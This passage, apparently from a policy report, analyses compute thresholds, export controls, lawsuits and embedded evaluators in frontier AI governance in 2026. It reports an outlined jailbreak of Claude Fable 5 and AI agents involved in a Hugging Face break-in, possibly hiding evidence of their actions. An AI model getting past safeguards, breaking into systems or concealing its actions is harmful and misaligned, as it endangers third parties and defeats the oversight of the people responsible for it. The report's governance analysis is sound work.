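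The formula leaves out reinforcement learning. It also needs figures that the leading American companies no longer publish, so outsiders have to guess them from clues such as a model's price and speed.

### Why compute says less than it did

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* describes how to measure this, by comparing models' scores with the compute that went into them. Ho and colleagues put the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of ten in

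ln(10) / ln(6) ≈ 1.3 years

or about 15 months. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would then take 10^25. The sixfold figure is uncertain, but even at threefold a year the drop would take only about two years.

Reinforcement learning has also changed how much capability developers get from each operation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and did more reinforcement learning. The laws count the compute used in this later training, but compute became a useful measure because of a scaling relationship found in pretraining. According to Bengio and colleagues, improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after pretraining, though more pretraining still helps.

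The count also omits computation at the time of use, which an attacker with enough money can buy as easily as any other customer.

Finally, a developer can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned several small open models on about 800,000 examples produced largely by its reasoning model R1. This made them much better at mathematics and coding, with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train R1.

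A compute threshold meant to cover the leading developers should rise as their training runs grow. But a threshold meant to cover every model that could help someone make a biological weapon has to fall as training becomes more efficient, and it will cover more developers every year.

### The Claude models below 10^26

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. His article is about a different measure, pretraining loss, which he considers a flawed basis for limits. He added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread, relays Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other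 later training, and quotes Kaplan's remark that many of the models used "considerably less".

A few days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, had attacked a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the threshold was about 100 times below the leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27, and would burden smaller developers. For most Claude models, the gap is less than tenfold. Sacks may still be right about smaller developers, since efficiency gains will let more of them build models as good as today's Claude. But the same gains mean that a higher threshold would miss those models.

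Some models may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models probably took more than 10^26 operations to train. He guesses that Fable 5 took about 3×10^26, and that methods developed since then could produce an equally good model with about 10^26. If so, a developer could soon train a model as good as Fable 5 without crossing the threshold.

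### What the definitions cover

Under SB 53, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), so developers cannot avoid the law by moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The models Kaplan described are below the threshold even when all of this compute is counted.

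Under SB 53, a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, at least one frontier model. If it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has the heaviest duties. If Anthropic has trained a model above the compute threshold, its staff have the law's whistleblower protections, and the company must publish and follow a safety framework.

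Some duties under SB 53 apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic does not have to publish a transparency report for a new Claude model below that threshold, and the law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving such models. Anthropic publishes system cards for its smaller models anyway, but could stop without breaking this part of the law.

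California also has no routine way to check which side of the threshold a model is on. The California Assembly committee analysis lists the required contents of a transparency report, which include a model's release date, languages and intended uses but not its training compute. A company can easily count training compute from its own records, but Kaplan's remark about public estimates suggests that the state could not reliably estimate it from outside.

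*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials concluded the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The law's narrow definition of an incident could explain this, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. But a similar break-in by a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would be exempt even if it killed someone.

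The EU's definition is broader. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total. The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, count synthetic data generation along with pretraining and fine-tuning, so a developer may have to include the compute used when one model writes training data for another. SB 53's definition does not mention synthetic data. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 treated distillation differently, covering any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

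EU law also requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it, and to include the training compute in its technical documentation. Many Claude models below California's threshold of 10^26 are probably above the EU's threshold of 10^25. But with efficiency improving sixfold a year, the EU's tenfold lower threshold offsets only about 15 months of efficiency gains.

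### Changing the number

| | What can change | Who decides | Procedure | Used by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | The 10^25 threshold | European Commission | The Parliament or the member states have three months to object, and can extend this by three more | Apparently not |
| EU designation | The status of one model | European Commission | On its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel | Apparently not |
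| California's annual review | The definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer | State legislature | The Department of Technology makes recommendations, which need a new law to take effect | First recommendations due by 1 January 2027 |

The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if it judges that the model's capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. It can consider benchmark results, the size and quality of the training data, and how many people and businesses use the model. This power could cover a small but dangerous model, but only if someone notices the model, and the scientific panel that can alert the Commission is still very new.

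California could have had a faster procedure. In July 2025, SB 53 would still have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. Legislators then replaced this power with the annual recommendations to meet objections from the bill's opponents. If the department recommends a new figure on 1 January 2027 and the legislature passes it that September, the figure would normally take effect in January 2028, 27 months after the Governor signed the bill. In that time, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about 12-fold if efficiency improves threefold a year, and about 56-fold if it improves sixfold. Either way, an ability that took 10^26 operations in September 2025 would take less than 10^25 by January 2028.

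The bill's drafters anticipated part of this and included a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, archived in AGORA, 2025). In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) warn that early choices about which companies to cover will shape how California manages risk for years.

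### Standards and the Code of Practice

A company covered by a law still has to know what counts as compliance. Legislators often leave the details to technical standards, which expert committees write and can revise without a new statute. In AI, writing these standards has been about as slow as passing legislation.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | European standards for the AI Act | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice |
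|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How an organisation manages its AI systems | High-risk uses such as hiring | General-purpose models |
| Start | About 2019 | May 2023 | September 2024 |
| Finish | December 2023 | Due April 2025, then late 2026 | July 2025 |
| Time taken | Four to five years | At least three years on the revised schedule | Under ten months |

International standards bodies work by consensus among national delegations, with rounds of comments and formal votes. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC work similarly and missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The lack of standards was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing to postpone the rules on high-risk uses.

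For general-purpose models, the Commission instead appointed independent experts to chair the drafting of a code of practice. Nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups, commented on successive drafts. The chairs could settle disputes themselves rather than wait for national delegations to agree, but they still finished ten weeks late, on 10 July 2025. That left companies about three weeks before their duties began.

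This comparison makes the code look somewhat better than it should, because its safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most capable models, and its drafters could build on those companies' own safety frameworks. The European standards have to work for thousands of products made by firms with little experience of AI safety.

The code is also voluntary. About two dozen companies had signed by August 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that do not sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that they comply. The code still gives regulators a common reference for most leading Western developers.

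The Commission has said it will review the code at least every two years. At the rates METR estimated in 2026, models' time horizons would grow roughly 50- to 100-fold between reviews two years apart, so the code will stay useful only if the Commission revises it sooner or if its duties are general enough to still apply after that much change. Under the Act, harmonised European standards are eventually meant to replace the code. Companies that follow the standards would be legally presumed to comply, but standards take much longer to write.

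### Other triggers

**Capability tests** measure what the law is meant to regulate. The AI Act covers a model with "high-impact capabilities" regardless of how much compute was used to train it. But Caputo asks how the EU's AI Office, with limited staff, would decide which models to test, and expects that in practice the compute threshold will mostly determine which models are covered. Tests also can't be run until a model has had at least some training, and models are nearing the maximum score on the best tests. A developer that wants to avoid regulation has little reason to draw out its model's full capabilities in testing. The dispute over Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how hard it would be for a court to enforce a sharp limit on such an imprecise measurement.

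**Company-level triggers** depend on the developer's size. They suit the risks of internal deployment because they can apply to everything a company builds, including models it never releases. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, uses size criteria that include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, and more than 500 employees working on AI. To be covered, a company would also need to have a system above a capability threshold set by a new state commission, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026).

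However, a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A small company can distil a capable model from a larger one, and a well-funded start-up may have no revenue. SB 53's revenue test also takes effect with a delay, because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until 2028.

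California's November report avoids part of this problem by recommending baseline standards for every AI company, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). No company could avoid these standards by staying below a threshold, but the state would have to keep them light enough for a start-up to meet or accept that fewer people will start AI companies. The report also recommends independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment.

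**Spending thresholds** are familiar to accountants and hard to reach by accident. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train at market prices for cloud computing, according to a California Assembly analysis. Falling prices would have undermined the second condition. An Nvidia H100 chip running at about 40% of its peak speed performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that training run would have cost about $140 million and been covered. Below about $1.44 an hour, it would have cost less than $100 million and been exempt. The bill's text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, also raised the dollar threshold each year with inflation, even though computing was getting cheaper.

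A limit on a company's total research spending would avoid some of this, because it would count the experiments behind better algorithms as well as the final training run. The ballot measure sets one at $500 million a year. But annual accounts arrive late, and a company could argue about which costs count as research or split them between affiliates.

A law's coverage depends on both which triggers it uses and how it combines them. SB 1047 and the ballot measure each cover only developers that meet every condition. The EU effectively requires only one, since the Commission can designate a model that is below the compute threshold. This allows the EU to cover a dangerous model trained with little compute, but only if the Commission's small AI safety unit finds it.

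## What governments can do under existing powers

A government that already has the power to act can do so without waiting for a new statute. In June 2026 the United States forced Anthropic's two most capable models offline about a day after the Treasury Secretary heard of a problem with one of them. Formal regulation can therefore be fast, although three other cases from the end of the year moved at very different speeds.

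| Case | Power used | From trigger to effect | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Export licence requirement, imposed by private letter | About one day | Both models offline for everyone; controls lifted after 18 days |
| Remote access to AI chips, November | Interim rule, in force before public comment | One week from a scandal, four years from the first chip controls | New licences required; existing data centres have until mid-February |
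| Cryptography research, December | None; the government asked | Apparently days | Companies restricted access to their findings but announced no pause |
| California's suit against OpenAI, November | Civil lawsuit | 17 weeks to file, probably years to judgment | Pending |

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else.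 The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day.

Accounts of the next day differ. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an official who said the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone by about 10 p.m.

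Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without the usual public notice and comment. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, as Just Security notes, but had never used one to control access to an AI model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed Lutnick's letter and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

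The government saved time mainly on assessment. Kessler said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call. If so, officials had about a day to evaluate Amazon's findings. Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing the same evidence with the government and others. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report.

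Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also said the threat was overstated. Anthropic had shown the report to the security specialist Katie Moussouris, who thought the researchers had asked the model only what ordinary defenders would ask. But David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. The public evidence favours Anthropic on this point.

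The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. Before Fable 5 came out, the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pressing for emergency export controls, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get an earlier Mythos model, then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic's side says the company promptly cut off a telecoms firm when asked.

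### How the controls ended

On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* shows from the letter's wording that this included their foreign employees. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But a US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that CAISI and the NSA had judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate. Both accounts can be true only if officials considered the safeguards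 strong but still wanted more.

In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. The department set no criteria for doing so and gave the company no right to a hearing or an appeal.

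### Whether using a model is an export

Export law applies most clearly to a model's weights, but Fable 5's weights stay on Anthropic's servers and users receive only answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds a plausible argument that some answers are controlled technology, such as those containing information needed to build cyberattack tools. That argument would justify controls on dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers.

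Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. BIS said in 2016 that "potential access" to a technology does not count as releasing it, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside export law. The provision Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but his order applied to citizens of every foreign country. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* says a perceived gap in BIS's powers helped prompt the bill.

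A customer sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. The order's doubtful legal basis had not delayed it, because Anthropic obeyed at once under threat of criminal and civil penalties. A company that defied such a letter and went to court might delay its effect, but judges might be reluctant to question a claim of national security.

### A chip rule in a week, or in four years

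The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A Chinese company could not freely buy those chips, even through a subsidiary abroad, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in May 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). But it could rent time on the same chips in another company's data centre in a country such as Malaysia. BIS had advised in 2009 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

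BIS filed a rule against such rentals on Monday 16 November 2026, four days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned. Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's report that the rule followed closer scrutiny of chip exports after an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia. Because it is an interim final rule, it took effect before public comment, on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January.

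Officials could not have written such a detailed rule in four days. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* describes work already under way and suggests that finishing it could help the department answer its critics. The scandal probably brought the date forward. The response took just over four years from the first chip controls, about as long as the EU AI Act took to impose its first duties on frontier developers.

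The rule avoids the legal problem with the Fable order because it controls the chips rather than their use over the internet. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", a threat that works because they will want more American chips.

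"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their peak speed for a year, they would perform

760 × (4 × 10^14 per second) × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 10^25 operations

which is the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk. A Chinese developer can still rent that much without triggering the new control, and perhaps more by using several data centres that are not linked. Even so, the limit would hurt a company trying to keep up with the frontier. The Business Times reported in November that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

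The same rule formally abolished the export category for AI model weights, which President Biden's administration had created in January 2025 and President Trump's had declined to enforce. If that category had been in use in June, Commerce would have had a firmer basis for controlling Fable 5's weights, but not public access to its answers.

### A request from the NSA

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating with it. The companies had told the government that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages.

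OpenAI and Anthropic replied on 5 December in their *Joint statement on recent advances in cryptography*. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. The government thus got some of what it wanted without a statute, rule or court order, but the companies could still decide whether to continue.

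The NSA had a similar dispute in 1977, when one of its employees, writing in a private capacity, warned that publishing new work on codes might break export rules. The researchers published anyway, and in the early 1980s the agency settled for a system in which researchers could voluntarily submit papers for review. A request in 2026 carries more weight because both companies have seen how quickly Commerce can act. But the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that slowing research would be a mistake, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If other labs' models can find the same weaknesses, a pause at two American companies would mainly delay the people trying to fix them.

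### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, 17 weeks after the company announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in. State officials had already concluded that the incident fell outside the reporting duty in California's AI statute. The state's central claim, the Los Angeles Times reported, was that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. Foreseeability is a basic concept in negligence law, which long predates AI.

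In cases like this, the state usually asks for civil penalties and an injunction, which is a court order to change the defendant's conduct. For a company as large as OpenAI, an order to change how it tests models would probably matter more than a penalty. A judge can grant a preliminary injunction within weeks, but the state would need to show that it was likely to win and that waiting would cause harm. OpenAI could reply that it has already fixed the main problems.

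A final judgment will probably take years. California sued the e-cigarette maker Juul in November 2019 and settled in April 2023. Santa Clara County sued makers of lead paint in 2000, and that case did not end until 2019. If the OpenAI case lasts as long as the Juul case, it will end in 2030, when newer models will have mostly replaced the ones involved.

The suit could still be useful sooner, because it lets the state demand internal documents and question staff under oath, which no outside evaluator can do. The state could, for example, ask about the warning two OpenAI employees reportedly gave executives about poor monitoring. A company would find it harder to argue that a danger was unforeseeable if its own staff had predicted it.

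### Does liability law need updating?

Some lawyers argue that general liability law can already deal with AI because it is technology-neutral. Negligence law requires reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm, whatever the product. American judges applied it to car makers in 1916, in a case about a collapsed Buick wheel, and in 1932 to tugboat owners who had not fitted working radios, even though most of the industry had not either. The second case means that an AI developer cannot excuse itself by pointing out that its rivals are just as careless.

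A well-known formula from a 1947 case, named after the judge Learned Hand, treats a defendant as careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that stopping a test costs a company $1 million and avoids a 1% chance of $500 million in damage. The expected loss is $5 million, so the company should stop the test. Nobody has to update the formula when models improve. As the danger grows, so does the care the law demands, and there is no lag while legislators write a new rule.

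The obvious reply is that damages come after the harm. This is not decisive by itself, because a company that expects to pay for its accidents has a reason to prevent them, and its insurers may insist on it. The economist Steven Shavell gave a better reason for doubt in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984): the threat of damages works poorly when the harm could exceed everything the company owns. If the company's total wealth is W, the most it can expect to lose is

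P × min(L, W)

When US agencies evaluate safety rules, they value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. By that measure, an attack that killed a million people would cause a loss of $13 trillion, over 13 times Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in June 2026. A developer of that size would have a financial reason to take less than a tenth of the care the danger justified. Even if the company had enough money to cover the loss, paying it would not repair the harm.

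Victims must also prove who harmed them, which is hard if an AI agent hides evidence of its actions or an anonymous attacker used an open-weight model. And judges have no settled standard of reasonable care for frontier AI. New safety rules would help, and Kornbluh suggests letting courts treat a breach of them as evidence of negligence, so that a plaintiff would not have to argue from first principles what a careful developer does.

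Existing liability law is reasonably well suited to cases where a chatbot gives one customer harmful advice, or where a break-in costs another company a few million dollars. It is a poor main defence against a catastrophe, because it provides the least deterrence against the largest potential harms.

### What government testers can do

To act quickly and well, a government needs people who already understand the models. In 2023, the United States and Britain each set up a body to test models, and both have since renamed theirs.

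| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Names | AI Safety Institute; Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025; now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | AI Safety Institute; AI Security Institute from February 2025 |
| Resources | About $10 million a year | About £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025 |
| Access before release | Voluntary, up to 30 days under a June 2026 executive order | Voluntary, by agreement with each company |
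| Power to demand a model | None of its own | None |

When each government first renamed its institute, it also moved away from the broad language of safety towards national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The British institute also said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A narrower mandate may suit a small team, but the American budget of $10 million is very small for any mandate. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year, it would pay for 40 of them and leave nothing for computing.

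Anthropic says that the US government and the UK institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. According to a source close to the company, Anthropic also told the US government the release date several times and heard no objection. The Commerce Department then forced the model offline three days after release. It is not clear that more access would have prevented this. The government had no agreed way to turn test results into a decision, so a phone call from a chief executive could restart the process.

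The June executive order was supposed to supply such a process. It gave security officials 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for deciding which models it covers, and it disclaimed any compulsory licensing. Kessler nevertheless told Congress that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate. After a government request, OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers. CAISI can't legally compel a company to hand over a model, but few companies would refuse when CAISI's parent department can shut their product down.

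### What the speed costs

The Fable order was fast partly because the government did not have to explain it. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the evidence, the criteria for lifting the controls, and whether other models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Other developers needed the same answers, because a company that does not know why the government banned a rival's model can't tell what to fix in its own. As a result, developers learned more from the order about staying on good terms with the White House than about safety.

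The order also came from an administration that had been fighting Anthropic for months. Earlier in the year, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, the government had told federal agencies to stop using its models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic. This does not prove that the motive was political. The NSA's worries came first, and the later request to OpenAI suggests that officials were not concerned only with Anthropic. But because the order was a private letter with no stated criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether it was a security decision or retaliation.

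Officials can undo these measures as easily as they impose them, which is useful when a measure is wrong but a drawback when it is sound. The measure on Fable 5, which may have been a mistake, lasted 18 days, whereas Congress took 38 years to narrow the Delaney Clause. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against licensing certain chips for China with case-by-case review. Ten months later, BIS was tightening controls on renting those chips.

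How quickly a government acts also depends on whether senior officials are paying attention. The bureau that stopped Anthropic within a day had not added any entity to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. It had also failed to act on a letter that four committee chairmen sent that month about other security risks.

Finally, export law was written to control what leaves the country or reaches foreigners, and that covers only part of the danger from frontier AI. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that such controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Chips provide one, so the November rule is more likely to work than the June order. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was running on OpenAI's own systems, and the company had no plans to release it. Commerce could have barred OpenAI's foreign staff from using that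 model, but export law gave it no obvious power to order OpenAI to stop the tests.

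## Proposals to make governance faster

The Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline within a day partly because officials did not need published criteria or have to give Anthropic a hearing. Most proposals for faster governance seek similar speed through adaptive regulation, meaning rules written in advance to change on a schedule or when set conditions are met. This helps only if it shortens the step causing the delay. Faster lawmaking, for example, could not have shortened the eight weeks OpenAI took to understand what its agents were doing.

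### Reporting on internal models

Regulators cannot respond to a model they don't know about. If dangers arise at random times, regulators relying on the quarterly summaries on internal models under California's SB 53 would learn of a danger six and a half weeks later on average, and 13 weeks later at worst. Monthly reports would cut the average delay to about two weeks.

METR has argued since early 2025 for more openness about models that have not been released to the public. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* asks companies to disclose dangerous capabilities and their policies for deciding when to scale up, but not every detail of a model. In March 2025, METR advised the US government to prepare to require reports on training runs and deployments above some scale, and to measure how far leading developers had automated their research.

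METR has also published a proposal for keeping the public better informed about the risk of loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this work aims to produce comprehensive assessments of the near-term risk across the industry, which testing one model at a time cannot provide. METR made a first attempt in a pilot at four companies in early 2026. The companies agreed to supply the information, but no law requires companies to take part in such assessments or sets a deadline for them.

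Negotiating over what to publish takes up much of the effort. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the pilot, complains in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) that evaluators have to justify in advance every piece of information they want to share. Cotra prefers an idea from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that roughly everyone should be able to see anything that any AI researcher can see. Outsiders would then detect dangers almost as early as insiders. But every competitor would also get the methods behind the fastest models, so the idea makes sense only within an agreement that limits what all of them may do with those methods.

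Aviation has a more modest system that works. In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington narrowly missed a mountain after misunderstanding their clearance to descend. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from across the industry. It removes the names, and the regulator waives penalties for most unintentional violations that people report within ten days. NASA is easier to trust because it cannot punish anyone.

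Frontier AI has no such system. Anthropic found its own models' break-ins only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search. With a shared reporting system, Anthropic could have learned in May what to look for, but only if the OpenAI staff who saw the first signs had thought them worth reporting.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for months or years, so they don't have to wait for it to send them a report. In October 2026, six METR employees began working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish its results. Anthropic gave up the veto it held when Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed its August Risk Report. It can still require redactions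 in a few categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

The arrangement should speed up both detection and assessment, because the evaluators can follow a model through training and ask staff about it the same day. It also lets them see what public documents leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the public version of the August Risk Report put the acceleration below a factor of two, while the private version, which METR read, added that it "seems plausible" the company had passed that mark.

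Anthropic's second partner is the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has more to lose than METR from alarming findings.

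*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The last objection is the most serious, because even an evaluator with no friends in the industry could do little if the company ended the arrangement.

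*Who Can Say No?* tries to fix this. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, start from Anthropic's own comparison with bank supervisors, who also work inside the firms they oversee. They point out that the bank does not control its supervisor's pay, and that a supervisor can move from questions to warnings to binding orders. Their version for AI would work like this:

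- **Who acts:** a supervisor inside the company, paid from a fund to which all participating developers contribute. The person who can order a stop does not report to the chief executive.
- **On what information:** the same access as an employee, plus a record of every consequential decision that names who made it and who objected.
- **Within what time:** a concern goes to a named senior manager, then the board, then an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. The contract would have to set the limits.
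- **What they can stop:** training runs above a stated amount of compute, releases above a stated capability, and agents working outside a sandbox.
- **Who can appeal:** the company, through a fast procedure. Anyone who overrides the supervisor has to give reasons, which become public.

A company could start on its own by publishing who now holds each of these powers. A contract would follow, and then a law. The stops would become binding only once enough developers had signed, so that the first to sign would not fall behind. Three of the people who wrote the proposal work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they have a stake in the idea. The proposal presents its fifty historical precedents as principles rather than proof.

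Banking also shows how the design can fail. The Swiss supervisor had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest ones, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose requiring supervisors to record and defend their decisions not to act. To guard against capture, US law bars senior bank examiners from joining a bank they oversaw until a year after they leave the regulator. METR's team would need a similar rule, since Anthropic has already offered a member of the team a job.

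Embedding by itself does little for democratic control. In November a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's study of its research. White (2026) replied for the company, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that it could not give the committee the unredacted report. So METR's evaluators had seen evidence that an elected parliament could not get. A statute could let a few security-cleared legislators or officials read the full text, as several countries do with intelligence reports.

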